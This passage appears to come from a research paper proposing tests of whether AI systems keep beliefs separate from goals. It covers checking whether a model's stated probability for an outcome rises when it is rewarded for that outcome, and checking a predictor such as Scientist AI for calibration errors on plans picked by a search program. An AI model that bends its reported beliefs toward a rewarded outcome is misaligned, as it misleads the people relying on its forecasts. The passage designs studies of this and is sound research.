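One useful test of whether a system's beliefs are separate from its goals would change the goal and keep the evidence fixed. Yamin and colleagues did a mild version by telling models they would be scored on the accuracy of their probabilities. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed their answers about as much as they did when asked the same question twice, while Llama's answers changed much more. A harder version would reward the system if a particular outcome occurred and measure whether its probability for that outcome rose.

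Researchers could also test separation by calculating the best actions from an agent's stated probabilities and known utilities, then comparing their payoff with that of the agent's own choices. The abstention experiment did this for one kind of decision. If the agent's own choices had a higher payoff, as they might when they reflect information missing from its stated probabilities, separation would discard something useful.

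A fair comparison must also count the computation each design uses. Both designs would get the same computing limit and the same tasks, with stakes ranging from the starving agent's to the well-fed one's. The score would be the reward minus a penalty for computation. A single process trained on one set of stakes will probably do well on those, so the test should also include stakes it was not trained on.

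Researchers usually check a predictor's calibration on a random set of questions. For a predictor such as Scientist AI, this check would miss the error in the example of the 100 plans. Researchers would have to check calibration on the actions that a search program picks, and repeat the check as the search gets larger.
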